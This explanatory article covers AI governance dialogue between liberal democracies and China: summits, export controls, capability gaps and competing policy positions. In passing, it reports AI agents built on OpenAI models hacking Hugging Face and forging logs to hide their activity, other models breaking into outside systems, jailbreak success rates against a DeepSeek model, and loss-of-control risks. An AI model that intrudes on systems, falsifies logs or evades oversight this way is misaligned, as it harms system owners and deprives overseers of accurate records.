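# Dialogue on AI governance between liberal democracies and China

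## What the dialogue is and who takes part

Liberal democracies and China discuss the governance of artificial intelligence (AI) at summits, in talks between governments and in private meetings of experts. AI governance means the laws, technical standards, agreements and institutions through which governments and companies control how people build and use AI. The discussion is young. American and Chinese presidents first took up AI at a meeting in 2023, according to Bucknall, Siddiqui and colleagues (2025), in *In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?*

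The underlying question is whether states that compete over AI and disagree about political rights can cooperate in governing it. The United States and China keep racing to build more powerful models while voicing worry about them, according to the Associated Press' *As the world debates the risks of AI* (2026). The disagreement over rights matters because a rule about what an AI system may write is also a rule about speech. *Promising Topics for U.S.-China Dialogues on AI Risks and Governance* (Siddiqui, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2025) cites earlier work in which American and Chinese content moderation standards diverge along with the two countries' political priorities. Two governments can therefore agree that AI should be safe but disagree about which outputs are unsafe.

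### Official and unofficial dialogue

Official talks, which diplomats call Track I, are between representatives who speak for their governments. American and Chinese officials met on AI in Geneva in May 2024, and in September 2026 they added an AI dialogue to their trade consultations, according to *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026) in the Chinese state newspaper Global Times. Because officials can commit their governments, they tend to arrive with approved positions and stay close to them.

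Unofficial dialogue, or Track II, brings together scientists, scholars or former officials who do not speak for their governments. One example is the International Dialogues on AI Safety, a series of meetings between Chinese and Western scientists. Participants can try out ideas that no ministry has approved, but they cannot promise that any ministry will act on them. When serving officials attend in a private capacity, diplomats call the meeting Track 1.5. These terms are applied loosely in practice. Siddiqui and colleagues count Henry Kissinger's 2023 conversations with President Xi Jinping as Track II, although Xi, unlike Kissinger, was still in office.

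Scholars define cooperation in different ways; this paragraph uses the definitions of Bucknall and colleagues. Cooperation goes beyond dialogue and includes both coordination and collaboration. In coordination, the weaker form, several parties recognise a shared view or agree on common goals, then act on them separately and in parallel. In collaboration, they do the work together.

Their example of coordination is the 2024 Seoul Ministerial Statement, in which ministers from 27 countries and the European Union declared a shared intent to guide AI towards good uses but set up no joint effort to act on it. For collaboration, they point to a joint testing exercise by the American and British AI safety institutes. The two institutes worked together again in July 2026 to assess Kimi K3, a model from the Chinese company Moonshot. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities*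 (2026), from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), includes a test that gave models a software flaw and measured how often they could turn it into a working attack.

Cooperation on AI between the American and Chinese governments has mostly meant coordination, which requires less trust because neither side has to open its laboratories or test data to the other.

### The Bletchley Declaration and shared responsibility

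The broadest coordination to include both China and the United States took place on 1 and 2 November 2023, when Britain hosted the first AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park. Twenty-eight countries and the EU agreed to *The Bletchley Declaration by Countries Attending the AI Safety Summit* (2023), which the UK government published. The signatories included China, the United States, India, Brazil, Japan, Nigeria and Saudi Arabia. New Zealand joined a year later.

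The Declaration is the usual reference for the shared responsibility principle, which holds that everyone who builds, uses or governs AI, in any country, has a duty to keep its risks under control. The phrase "shared responsibility" does not appear in the text, but the principle draws on two passages. In one, the signatories affirm that "all actors have a role to play" in making AI safe, naming nations, international forums, companies, civil society and academia. In the other, they assign a "particularly strong responsibility" to developers of frontier AI, meaning the most capable general-purpose models at a given time, who are to meet it through safety testing, evaluations and other suitable measures. The British government described the outcome as "shared agreement and responsibility", as quoted in McCarron's *Bletchley Declaration signed at UK AI Safety Summit*, written for the law firm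 Burges Salmon.

So everyone shares the responsibility, but some bear more of it, and a small number of companies, most of them American or Chinese, bear the most. The text is much less clear about what governments owe each other.

The signatories mostly commit to learning about the risks of frontier AI and meeting again, though they also resolve to act on those risks "as appropriate". They name deliberate misuse and loss of human control, and express particular concern about cybersecurity, biotechnology and disinformation. They plan to build a shared scientific understanding of the risks and to support an international research network. Each country will also write its own policies in light of the risks, which may include more transparency from developers, better ways of evaluating models and more expertise inside government. The countries can therefore collaborate on the science but only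 coordinate on policy, since each legislates for itself.

The text contains no binding duties, no way to check whether signatories comply and no penalty for those that do not. It sets no capability level at which a developer must stop, and no obligation to warn other states of an accident. It also omits military AI and the trade in advanced chips, two of the most contentious issues between Washington and Beijing.

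The Declaration's signatories say that AI governance needs to address the protection of human rights, but they do not define those rights or name anyone to judge whether a state respects them. They also accept that countries may classify risks according to "national circumstances and applicable legal frameworks". This flexibility probably made it easier for governments with opposed ideas of political freedom to sign the same document. It also makes the Declaration weaker evidence of agreement, because a signature shows only that a government accepts a general duty to protect human rights.

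### Geopolitical siloing

The consensus only partly held at the next summit, in Seoul in 2024. Siddiqui and colleagues note that China did not join the governments' statement there, although Zhipu AI, a major Chinese developer, signed the companies' pledges. China's absence from the statement is a small example of geopolitical siloing, the separation of AI research, standards and governance into blocs that exchange little with each other. Siloing can affect research, rules and institutions separately or together.

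Research siloing occurs when scientists in different blocs stop writing papers together, visiting one another or sharing data and models. Co-authorship is the easiest sign to count. Bucknall and colleagues report that American and Chinese researchers work together more than those of any other two countries, and that China passed the United Kingdom in 2017 to become the Americans' largest partner and has remained so. In AI safety, however, a large majority of the work by American researchers has no foreign co-author, so work with Chinese researchers is a small share of the total even though China is the largest partner.

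Rules and standards are siloed when blocs set requirements so incompatible that a product or safety test accepted in one is of no use in the other. Rules can differ without being siloed. For example, American regulation tends to prohibit particular uses, while China requires licences for certain systems, but a company could in principle satisfy both. Countries can also compete over standards without siloing them, as long as they take part in the same standards bodies. The first Trump administration used NIST to compete with China inside international standards bodies, and the Biden administration then created exemptions that let American companies deal with Chinese organisations on standards work.

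Institutional siloing occurs when governments build summits, networks and testing bodies that the other side does not join. China's absence from the Seoul statement is an example. Zhipu's signature at the same summit shows that a company can take part in an arrangement its government has declined.

Export controls, the legal limits on selling advanced chips and related technology to named countries or firms, restrict what Chinese laboratories can train, but they do not forbid American and Chinese scientists from publishing together.

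### The participants

The United States has most of the leading AI companies and controls much of the trade in advanced chips. Its official AI testing body is the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of NIST. The tone of policy has shifted between presidents, and the second Trump administration avoids the word "safety". But Siddiqui and colleagues find a good deal of continuity in chip controls, efforts to shape international standards and a limited willingness to negotiate with Beijing.

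Two ministries are prominent in China's dealings with Washington. The Ministry of Foreign Affairs sets out the general position. Its spokesperson Guo Jiakun said on 28 September 2026 that China was ready to continue exchanges with the United States through a government dialogue on AI, and that the United Nations (UN) should have the central role in global governance. The state news agency Xinhua reported his remarks in Japanese in *米国とＡＩ政府間対話などで意思疎通維持へ 中国外交部* (2026). The Ministry of Commerce handles the trade consultations and announced the September dialogue on AI. Vice Premier He Lifeng leads the Chinese side in those consultations. This puts AI in the same negotiation as tariffs and investment, which brings it regularly before senior officials but also ties it to disputes unrelated to safety.

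Britain convened the Bletchley summit. Ministers told the UK Parliament that they had also launched the world's first AI Safety Institute, a government body that tests models and researches their risks. It is now called the AI Security Institute. The EU signed the Bletchley Declaration alongside six of its member states and has its own binding law, the AI Act.

The UN includes the many countries that were not at the Bletchley summit. In 2024 its General Assembly adopted a resolution on safe and trustworthy AI that the United States led and China co-sponsored.

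AI companies also take part in the dialogue. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind in the West, and Moonshot, DeepSeek and Zhipu (now Z.ai) in China, build the systems under discussion and know the most about them. Scientists supply evidence and often start conversations that governments later join. Britain chose Yoshua Bengio, the Canadian deep-learning pioneer, to lead an international report on the state of the science, and he also co-wrote Bucknall and colleagues' paper on cooperation between rivals.

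### How close the American and Chinese models are

*How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) estimates that at the end of 2026 the best Chinese model with a published score was about three months behind the best American one on a general measure of ability. An open-weight model is one whose trained parameters anyone can download and run. The strongest American models are closed, so customers can use them only through a company's service. Raschka took each open-weight model's score on the Artificial Analysis Progress Index, a common scale for models of different dates, and found the first day on which a publicly available closed model had scored as high.

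On 3 December, Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro stood at 337 and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 at 368. An earlier Anthropic model had reached Kimi's level 93 days before. The lag was 64 days when Moonshot released the weights on 4 November, and the other 29 days had passed since then. A lag counted this way grows by one day every day until the next strong release, so it depends heavily on the date of measurement.

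Raschka compared open models with closed ones, which is not quite the same as comparing China with the United States. The national gap would be smaller if China had a stronger model with closed weights. It would be larger if American laboratories had better models they hadn't released, and Raschka acknowledges that companies may have reached these scores earlier in private. China is ahead among open-weight models. The best American one, Amazon's Ergo, was 177 days behind the closed frontier.

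Other measures give different gaps. *Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro flirts with open weights leadership* (Franzen, 2026) reported that Kimi K3.1 Pro ranked above OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on a related index at its launch in October. The lag is longer in cybersecurity. *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, a study by Barry for the research group Epoch AI, places the best open-weight model, Z.ai's GLM-5.3, six to seven months behind closed models. The US government's *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek V4 Pro*, published by NIST, put that Chinese model about eight months behind in April 2026, but that was half a year before Kimi K3.1 Pro came out. *China narrowing AI gap with US* (2026), in the Chinese state newspaper China Daily, gave a gap of around 3 percent in October. That percentage is hard to interpret without knowing the scale used. On the index that Raschka used, Kimi's December score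 was about 8 percent below Claude's.

Measuring China's lag in months is also disputed. In an essay on the forum LessWrong, *"How many months are Chinese models behind" is the wrong question*, tilmanr and Schaeffer (2026) divide Chinese capability into a homegrown part and a part derived from the United States through smuggled chips, espionage and, above all, distillation, the training of one model on the outputs of a stronger one. If the second part is large, a slowdown by American companies would slow Chinese ones too, and the present gap is a poor guide to what would happen. The distribution of hardware gives this argument some support. According to Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, 72 percent of the world's AI computing power since 2022 has gone to the United States and about 10 percent to China. Chinese laboratories are much closer to American ones in results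 than in equipment. Borrowing from American models could explain that, but so could better use of scarce chips.

### Four positions

Governments and experts take four main positions. Some want talks with China on a few narrow dangers that threaten both sides. Others are wary of China's motives and want the democracies to organise among themselves first. The Chinese government calls for a global system with the UN at its centre. A fourth group wants other countries and the UN to take on the work without waiting for the United States. They disagree about whether the same words mean the same thing in Chinese and Western texts, whether technical cooperation strengthens a rival, what the talks so far have achieved, and how far research and governance have already split.

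## The case for talking about narrow, shared risks

Supporters of limited engagement expect the United States and China to keep competing over AI while they talk, but differ on how much the talks should cover. In *America and China Can Make AI Safer*, Knight and Singer (April 2026) argued for cooperation on how to test models and build safeguards. In *How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks*, written for the Brookings Institution, MacCarthy and Schonander (July 2026) favoured a modest exchange of technical practices. The Center for American Progress (September 2026) went further in *The U.S. and China Must Explore Pacing the Frontier*, asking both governments to discuss slowing AI development.

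Advocates of these talks say that the worst harms from AI cross borders and that neither country can prevent them alone. They also warn that one side may mistake the other's accident for an attack. They argue that talking about these dangers requires neither trust nor an end to the competition.

### Why rivals might need to talk

Someone in any country can use an AI model built in any other to engineer a pathogen or attack a hospital network. Knight and Singer conclude that neither country benefits from a race in which either one's models could cause a catastrophe anywhere. Economic damage would spread too. *Trump-Xi Summit in Beijing Should Make Shared AI Risks a Priority* (2026), an earlier article by MacCarthy and Schonander, cites two scholars who compare the global effects of a cyberattack on much of China's manufacturing to those of the COVID pandemic.

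American safeguards alone cannot prevent such harms, because a user refused by an American model can turn to a Chinese one. Knight and Singer cite US government tests of DeepSeek's R1-0528, an open-weight model from May 2025. When testers used standard jailbreaks, or techniques for getting around safety controls, the model gave harmful responses 94 percent of the time, compared with 8 percent for similar American systems. That model is now old, but MacCarthy and Schonander cite an evaluation in which a later one, Moonshot's Kimi K2.5, refused requests about biological weapons less reliably than American models did.

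China depends on American precautions in turn. The Center for American Progress suggests that the Communist Party worries less about its own laboratories producing an uncontrollable model than about an American company rushing one out under pressure from investors. This is a guess about Beijing's thinking, but a plausible one, because American companies build the most capable models.

A technical lead over China only delays these risks. In spring 2026, Anthropic's Claude Mythos model found thousands of serious software flaws. In ChinaTalk's *Xi-Trump to talk AI Safety, Huh?*, the host Jordan Schneider reasoned that if China is nine months behind, a Chinese laboratory will have a similar model in nine months, and criminals may exploit it. Barry's later estimate of the lag in cybersecurity suggests an even shorter wait.

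An AI accident could be misread because it is hard to tell what an AI system is doing and who ordered it. Lawfare, a law and national security publication, published a scenario in which an American autonomous weapon loses contact with its swarm in the South China Sea. The US military would want to tell the Chinese military quickly that the machine's behaviour was unintended. Logogram's *A U.S.-China Communication Channel on AI Incidents* adds the case of a compromised AI system that attacks critical infrastructure in several countries at once.

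Those scenarios are hypothetical, but AI systems have since broken into outside networks without being told to. In July 2026, nearly 700 AI agents built on OpenAI models hacked the AI company Hugging Face and forged logs to hide their activity, according to The Jerusalem Post's *US, China to discuss AI safety risks, cooperation on cyberattacks*. If the agents had hacked a Chinese bank instead, officials in Beijing would have had to decide whether the US government had ordered the attack.

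The last step in the argument, that rivals can talk without trust, comes mainly from Matt Sheehan of the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace. In *A Path Forward on AI Safety for the United States and China*, Sheehan (2026) proposes "AI safety in parallel", in which each country reduces the risks of its own systems for its own security, whatever the other does. He calls trust between the two "unrealistic and unnecessary".

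Detailed discussion often shows whether the other side has thought hard about a danger and built defences against it. Sheehan does not expect Americans to believe a Chinese official who merely claims to take a risk seriously, but they can combine their impression from such discussions with their own analysis of China's interests to estimate what it will do. Without any such information, Sheehan warns, each government will assume that the other is ignoring safety to win.

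The Cold War offers a precedent. American scientists gave the Soviet Union information about technology for preventing the unauthorised use of nuclear weapons, as Knight and Singer recall. RAND's *How Might the United States Engage with China on AI Security* (2025) treats this sharing as a gain for both sides and credits earlier contact between them with making it possible. A lack of earlier contact impeded similar cooperation with China and Pakistan, even though circumstances favoured it. If the same is true of AI, governments that wait for a crisis to start talking may be unable to cooperate when they need to.

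### A two-country example

Whether rivals can manage without an agreement depends on who gains from a precaution. As an illustration with invented numbers, suppose the United States and China can each take a precaution against some danger. Each precaution costs the country that takes it 2 units and saves each country 1.5 units, because the danger crosses borders.

A country that acts alone gives up 2 and gains 1.5, leaving it 0.5 worse off, while its rival gains 1.5 without acting. If both act, each gives up 2 and gains 3, half from its own precaution and half from the other's, so both end up 1 better off than if neither had acted. But whatever its rival does, each country does better by 0.5 if it takes no precaution, so neither acts, a situation game theorists call a prisoner's dilemma.

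Now suppose the precaution saves the country that takes it 2.5 and still saves the other 1.5. Each country then gains 0.5 by acting alone, so it has reason to act whether or not its rival does.

| Who acts | Precaution saves its maker 1.5 | Precaution saves its maker 2.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Neither | 0 each | 0 each |
| Only the United States | US −0.5, China +1.5 | US +0.5, China +1.5 |
| Both | +1 each | +2 each |

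When a precaution's benefit to the country taking it is 1.5, the two countries need an agreement they can verify. A country that secretly breaks the agreement while its partner complies gets 1.5, more than the 1 it would get by complying. When the benefit is 2.5, the obstacle is that a country may not know how to carry out the precaution. Teaching it how also benefits the country that teaches it, which gains 1.5 once its rival acts.

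Testing one's own models to see whether they can help with cyberattacks or biological weapons probably resembles the 2.5 case. A criminal can use a Chinese model against Chinese hospitals as easily as against American ones, so China has its own reasons to test. Keeping experimental agents from escaping a company's network is similar. For these risks, the governments mainly need to exchange information.

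Slowing down frontier AI development looks more like the 1.5 case. The country that slows down falls behind, while both countries become safer. US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent reasoned this way on 8 September 2026, in remarks quoted by the Center for American Progress: "We can't pause. You can't, because the Chinese won't pause." That is a sound reason not to pause alone, but it doesn't rule out a pause that both countries could verify, although Bessent did not propose one.

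Sharing information can sometimes make an agreement unnecessary. If Chinese leaders underestimate a danger, they may also underestimate the benefit of a precaution, and good evidence could persuade them to act in their own interest. The Center for American Progress quotes Helen Toner of Georgetown University, who recommends influencing China by honestly showing what American laboratories have observed. The Center therefore wanted the American side to open the September talks with a technical briefing on the Hugging Face attack and take questions.

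### What the proposals would discuss

Most of these proposals include misuse by non-state groups. MacCarthy and Schonander's short list starts with cyberattacks and biological, chemical and nuclear weapons. It also includes reliability failures, such as defective code or mistaken recommendations that could cause catastrophic harm to critical infrastructure.

American and Chinese officials may not fear non-state groups equally. In the ChinaTalk discussion, Sheehan suggested that China worries less than the United States about foreign terrorists and more about the United States itself. Julian Gewirtz, a former senior director for China on the US National Security Council, disagreed. He attributed China's relative lack of concern about AI-assisted chemical and biological weapons to its assumptions about what AI adds to existing capabilities. Better evidence about AI models could change Chinese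 officials' minds if Gewirtz is right, but it may not be enough on its own if Sheehan is.

Knight and Singer focus on testing methods. They want the two countries to compare how they organise red teams, the groups that attack a model's safety controls to find weaknesses. The countries would also discuss laboratory studies that test whether AI help lets researchers of differing expertise make dangerous compounds faster or more accurately than published literature would. These talks would cover safe procedures for the experiments, including harmless substitutes for the dangerous substances. The countries could also compare safeguards outside the model, such as content filters and limits on use.

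China would have safety research to contribute. Knight and Singer note that in July 2025 the state-backed Shanghai AI Lab tested 18 language models across seven areas of risk and found biological and chemical risks in most of them. Monthly output of Chinese papers on frontier AI safety rose by about 60 percent between June 2025 and April 2026, according to figures from the consultancy Concordia AI that Jewish World Review published. But Sheehan told ChinaTalk that Chinese companies' own tests for frontier risks were nowhere near the American level, partly because the companies put their effort into complying with state regulation. American advice on testing could therefore help protect Americans from risks in Chinese models.

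The Center for American Progress prioritizes loss of control, the danger that people can no longer oversee or correct an advanced AI system. It wants the governments to consider "pacing the frontier", or moderating the speed of AI development so that safety research can keep up. Kelly, Beall and Elmgren (2026) also put loss of control first in *Ahead of Beijing*. After presenting their case in Shanghai and Beijing in April, they reported finding a basis for structured dialogue.

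The Center proposed five results for the September talks:

- an incident channel, by which each government could warn the other of urgent AI dangers;
- a narrow definition of a "genuine security threat", a phrase it took from a Chinese state broadcaster's post;
- a working group on how each side uses tests and restrictions to pace development;
- a joint declaration that both sides should publish research on alignment (making AI systems pursue the aims people intend) and on control;
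- a statement by the two presidents.

The publishing proposal could work even if China ignored it, because Chinese developers could still use American alignment research to make their own models safer, including open-weight models that people elsewhere download. Pacing, by contrast, requires each country to give something up for a shared benefit. The Center does not specify a mechanism, and nobody could yet say what China would have to do or how the United States would check compliance.

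MacCarthy and Schonander think it is too early to negotiate limits on AI. They reject former Biden administration official Chris McGuire's suggestion that the talks should aim for constraints on Chinese AI and modest ones on American AI. They also consider analyst Paul Triolo's hope for agreed red lines premature. In the talks they propose, neither side would make its safety measures conditional on the other's.

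Advocates of narrow talks take as their model the 2024 statement in which Presidents Biden and Xi affirmed human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons. As they read it, each country already wanted this restraint for its own reasons, so the leaders negotiated only when and how to announce it. Talks of this kind can spread precautions that a country would take on its own (see 2.5), but they will not produce a precaution that each country would take only if the other did.

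### What they keep off the table

Singer, Sheehan and the Center for American Progress all want to keep American export controls on advanced chips from dominating the safety talks. Singer (2026), in *Trump and Xi Should Tackle a Previously Impossible AI Conversation*, rejects trading chips for safety and any grand bargain to end the competition. Sheehan argues that a government cannot solve a hard, changing technical problem with half-hearted measures that it adopts only as a concession. The Center for American Progress fears that complaints about export controls and distillation could take up the whole meeting.

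MacCarthy and Schonander also have a political reason for keeping chips separate from the safety talks. Doing so lets supporters of tighter controls back the talks, as McGuire does.

MacCarthy and Schonander propose discussing how to make open-weight models more secure, but not pressing China to restrict them. Nearly all Chinese models are open, so China would take such pressure as an attempt to hold back its industry. The United States would also be asking China for restrictions it doesn't impose itself. MacCarthy and Schonander also exclude Chinese access to the strongest American models from the proposed talks. Access might help Chinese institutions find and repair flaws in their software, but it has become politically impossible in Washington. Anthropic had already refused a Chinese think tank's request to use Mythos.

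Knight and Singer argue that the countries should share how they look for dangers but not what they find. They rule out sharing the exact methods for making a model misbehave, the biological or chemical knowledge that would make it dangerous, and any safeguard that requires access to the model's inner workings. Such details could reveal trade secrets, strengthen a rival's models or help someone build a weapon.

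The boundary is not always clear, because a test for a dangerous ability can also help a developer build that ability. Sheehan's rule of thumb is to share a technique if it would make a model, say, 25 percent safer and only 2 percent more capable, but there is no agreed way to measure either change.

### Washington's change of mind

When the second Trump administration took office, its senior officials openly mocked AI safety, Gewirtz told ChinaTalk, which made talks with China on the subject a non-starter. Anthropic's announcement of Mythos on 7 April 2026 changed this within weeks. The company said that the model had found previously unknown flaws in software and that it would not release it to the public. Three days later Bessent and Federal Reserve Chair Jerome Powell called finance leaders together to discuss the threat to banks, according to GZERO Media's *Could Mythos prompt Trump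 admin U-turn on AI regulation?*

Later that month Vice President JD Vance told the heads of the largest AI companies that such models could disrupt small-town banks, hospitals and water plants, as Ramkumar, Schwartz and Andrews (2026) reported in *How Anthropic's Mythos threw the White House AI strategy into chaos*. The White House began to consider formal oversight of the most advanced models. But David Sacks, the adviser behind its earlier hands-off policy, doubted that the threat was existential, provided people used the new tools to strengthen their defences.

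The alarm soon affected U.S. policy toward China. *Fears of an AI breakthrough force the U.S. and China to talk* (2026) described quiet discussions of an emergency channel before President Trump's visit to Beijing in May. Jake Sullivan, Biden's former national security advisor, said he had urged the incoming Trump team to continue his dialogue with China and found little interest, but that this had "all changed in the past few weeks."

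It is unclear which government pressed harder. Sheehan had the impression that the Americans were pushing the subject, though he said this was not based on inside information. But Republic World's *Trump–Xi Summit Puts AI Rivalry in Spotlight Amid Mythos Model Shockwaves* cited a source who said China had proposed a formal dialogue led by Bessent and a Chinese vice finance minister.

In an interview at the summit, Bessent announced plans for a protocol to keep non-state actors from exploiting the most powerful models, and called keeping the American lead "of utmost importance" (Lawder 2026, *US, China Are Discussing AI Guardrails to Safeguard Most Powerful Models*). China's foreign ministry confirmed on 19 May that the presidents had agreed to hold a dialogue between governments. Defence chief Pete Hegseth also called the guardrail talks productive and said it was "our job to run the fastest"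 (Mitchell, *Hegseth*).

The summer's incidents came too late to explain that decision, but they made loss of control harder to dismiss. OpenAI and Anthropic both disclosed that their models had hacked outside systems, and more than 1,300 employees of leading AI companies signed a letter calling for international efforts to pace automated AI development. The Jerusalem Post reported that by early September the United States wanted to discuss monitoring AI-directed cyberattacks and had floated the idea of laboratories in both countries policing themselves and sharing information. A White House official denied at the time that any AI meeting was planned for mid-September.

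Bessent was soon speaking in public much as advocates of engagement do. He told Curi and Caputo (2026), in *Scoop*, that the United States was open to talks on "avoiding shared risks". On 20 September, after meeting Vice Premier He Lifeng, he said that Washington had proposed a way for the two governments to notify each other of AI incidents affecting national security. He spoke of "common goals and common threats", according to Sedensky (2026), in *Bessent*. The administration had accepted the case for exchanging information but not for mutual restraint, and Trump still resisted calls to slow down on the ground that this would help China catch up.

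### The objection from competition

Critics think proponents of such talks underrate the competition. In May 2026 Aalok Mehta of the Center for Strategic and International Studies said there was almost no support among American policymakers for formal talks with China on AI governance. He attributed this to a belief in a "winner-takes-all race". On this view, the first country to build AI that improves itself will leave all others behind, and even a short delay could be decisive.

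Others distrust China as a partner. Senator Richard Blumenthal told Semafor that the two countries were "more competing than cooperating" and that a dialogue would probably involve theft of intellectual property. Daniel Remler, who took part in the 2024 talks for the State Department, doubts China's claims that it isn't interested in human-level general AI. *Fears of an AI breakthrough* also reports a wider worry that Beijing will present itself as the weaker party to win concessions, as Washington believes it did over trade and cybersecurity.

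Advocates of engagement reply that their proposals already assume rivalry. If the talks are not a negotiation, the United States has nothing to concede in them. Limits on technical detail are meant to protect American secrets, although it is unclear how much would still leak. Chow (2026) reports in *Renewed US-China AI dialogue serves US security interests* that former officials also argue talks help the United States compete by giving it insight into China's advances and vulnerabilities. China would presumably learn about the United States in the same way.

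This reply is strongest for precautions that cause little delay. If the race is winner-takes-all, any delay loses far more than the 2 in the example, and a precaution that saves whoever takes it 2.5 may no longer be worthwhile. A test that adds a few days to a release could still be justified, but a long pause would not. Sheehan notes that China introduced the world's most extensive AI rules over four years without dramatically slowing innovation, which suggests that some precautions cause little delay. The evidence is limited, however, because the early rules mostly controlled the content AI systems showed the public, and the safeguards for autonomous agents are still emerging.

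Sheehan accepts that safety in parallel may not be enough, depending on how the technology develops. He would treat binding agreements as a bonus for now and adapt quickly if the danger grew. The Center for American Progress wants to start discussing pacing now, because it considers time the scarcest resource in AI safety and fears that both governments will otherwise start too late.

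## The case for caution and for democracies organising first

Most prominent sceptics would let American and Chinese officials meet. But they doubt that Beijing would keep a serious agreement on AI safety, and they want the United States, or the democracies together, to be in a stronger position before seeking one. McGuire, who led AI policy towards China on President Biden's National Security Council, made the fullest version of this case in *How Trump Should Approach AI Talks With China*, shortly before the May 2026 summit. He accepts that a terrorist with an AI-designed biological weapon would threaten both countries, and that reducing such risks will eventually require cooperation. For now he would confine any talks to safety and tighten export controls as far as possible, a policy he calls "maximum pressure".

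Opinion in Congress does not follow party lines. Semafor quoted three senators in May. James Lankford, a Republican, supported the administration's plan for talks. Andy Kim, a Democrat and former diplomat, was open to them but wanted details. Richard Blumenthal, also a Democrat, was the most sceptical of the three.

### Talks as a route to advanced chips

McGuire believes that fear of falling further behind the United States drives Chinese AI policy much more than fear of terrorists does, and that Beijing therefore treats safety talks as a way to obtain technology. His main evidence is the 2024 Geneva meeting, where the Chinese side complained about chip controls while the Americans wanted to discuss extreme risks. Singer, who favours talks, describes the meeting similarly. A working-group paper from the National Committee on American Foreign Policy (NCAFP, 2026) listed looser high-tech export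 controls among Beijing's aims for the May summit.

Washington has given Beijing some reason to think the controls are negotiable. In November 2025, during a trade truce with China, the Commerce Department agency that runs the controls suspended a rule extending restrictions to affiliates of listed companies for one year (Bureau of Industry and Security, 2025). AsiaOne's *Nvidia stops shipping US-approved AI chips to China* (2026) reports that, after a summit with Xi the same year, Trump said he would allow sales of the H200, a powerful Nvidia processor. Matt Pottinger, an architect of the first Trump administration's China policy, had already co-signed an open letter that called an earlier easing of controls on the weaker H20 chip "a strategic misstep", according to Chatham House's *Trump's AI chip deal with Nvidia and AMD sets a dangerous precedent* (2025).

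The best reply is that Beijing turned away most of the chips Washington offered. AsiaOne reported that about 600,000 H200s were sitting in Hong Kong in November 2026 because Beijing had withheld approval for large-scale imports. US Trade Representative Jamieson Greer said the two sides had not discussed chip controls at the May summit. Trivium China (2026), a consultancy, concluded that easing the controls was no longer a top priority for Beijing because they push Chinese companies to use Chinese chips.

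This weakens McGuire's account of Chinese motives but doesn't refute it. A government could refuse H200s to protect its own chipmakers and still want newer chips, chipmaking machinery or computing power rented abroad. It could also have more than one aim in the talks. Before the summit, China's ambassador in Washington, Xie Feng, urged the two countries to "check brakes before setting off", according to AI Safety in China, a newsletter. A sceptic would answer that such remarks don't commit China to anything.

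### The export controls and the November 2026 rule

The United States has restricted sales of advanced AI chips to China since October 2022. Until January 2026, applications to sell China the H200 or a comparable chip faced a presumption of refusal. Under the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026), officials now judge each application separately. The seller must show that American customers will not wait longer for their orders, and that its shipments to China will not exceed half of what it ships for use in the United States. An American laboratory must test the chips first, and the buyer must screen whoever uses them remotely. More powerful chips still face a presumption of refusal.

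Washington cleared about ten Chinese companies, including Alibaba and Tencent, to buy up to 75,000 Nvidia H200 chips each, according to *The last Trump-Xi AI talks produced nothing. Round two* (Stan, 2026). Few chips had arrived by July. Nvidia then sold $2.4 billion of chips from the H200's product family to China in the quarter to 25 October. But on 17 November its interim chief executive, Colette Kress, said without giving a reason that shipments had stopped and that the company had no current plans for more.

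Limits on shipments left open another route, which was to rent American chips in a third country. A Chinese company could train a model in a Malaysian data centre without importing anything. On 16 November, as Trump set off for Asia, the administration issued a rule to close this route. It took effect on 19 November, the day he met Xi in Shenzhen. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) sets out the main changes:

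- An exporter needs a licence if it knows that advanced chips will go to a data centre providing "significant" computing power to companies with headquarters or a parent in China. Data centres that already do so have 90 days to obtain a licence.
- Exporters also need a licence to send such chips to Singapore, Malaysia, Thailand, Indonesia or Brazil, because American officials fear that traders there will divert them. Buyers with American headquarters are exempt.

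"Significant" means more than 12 million units of total processing performance, the regulators' measure of computing speed. The January rule covers chips rated below 21,000 units. About 570 chips at that rating would reach the new threshold, while companies train frontier models on tens of thousands of chips. The threshold therefore covers even fairly small rentals.

The Treasury and the National Security Council wrote the rule's text, according to the Bureau of Industry and Security's *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026). ("Super intelligence", or SI, is the administration's name for AI in general.) Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent was also preparing the AI dialogue with China, so his department was arranging talks and tightening controls in the same month, much as McGuire had advised. Domestic politics may explain the timing just as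 well. The Straits Times' *US to curb China's access to AI chips* (2026) linked the rule to reports that the Commerce Department had ignored chip smuggling. In the House Select Committee on the CCP's *Commerce Rule Closes Loophole China Was Exploiting* (2026), the committee's chair, John Moolenaar, welcomed the rule and said that the best American chips were "simply not for sale to our foremost enemy".

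China called the rule "typical economic coercion" that ran counter to the two countries' common understandings, according to *China Condemns US Chip Curbs on Five Nations Ahead of Trump Visit* (Deccan Chronicle, 2026). The presidents still had a friendly hour-long meeting, although the chip disputes stayed unresolved (Ng, 2026, *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger*). That is some evidence against the fear that tighter controls will end all dialogue. But in May the analyst Paul Triolo, quoted by the news site Domino Theory, had made a narrower prediction that publicly attributing Chinese progress to loopholes and theft would make *technical* safety talks harder. The summit is little evidence against that prediction, because a friendly meeting between presidents doesn't show much about whether engineers will speak openly.

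### The proposal to exchange chips for safety

Sebastian Mallaby of the Council on Foreign Relations wants Washington to consider a "chips for safety" deal, in which the United States would ease its controls on advanced chips and China would commit to stronger AI safety measures. He calls the controls "an act of aggression" and notes that they did not prevent China from building powerful AI, so he sees no reason to rule out compromising on them.

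Beijing presumably wants the United States to loosen its chip controls. McGuire reports that Chinese officials and AI companies have repeatedly called the controls the biggest constraint on the country's AI development. He expected China to produce only about 2 percent as much AI computing power as American firms in 2026. More chips would help Chinese laboratories more than almost any other American concession.

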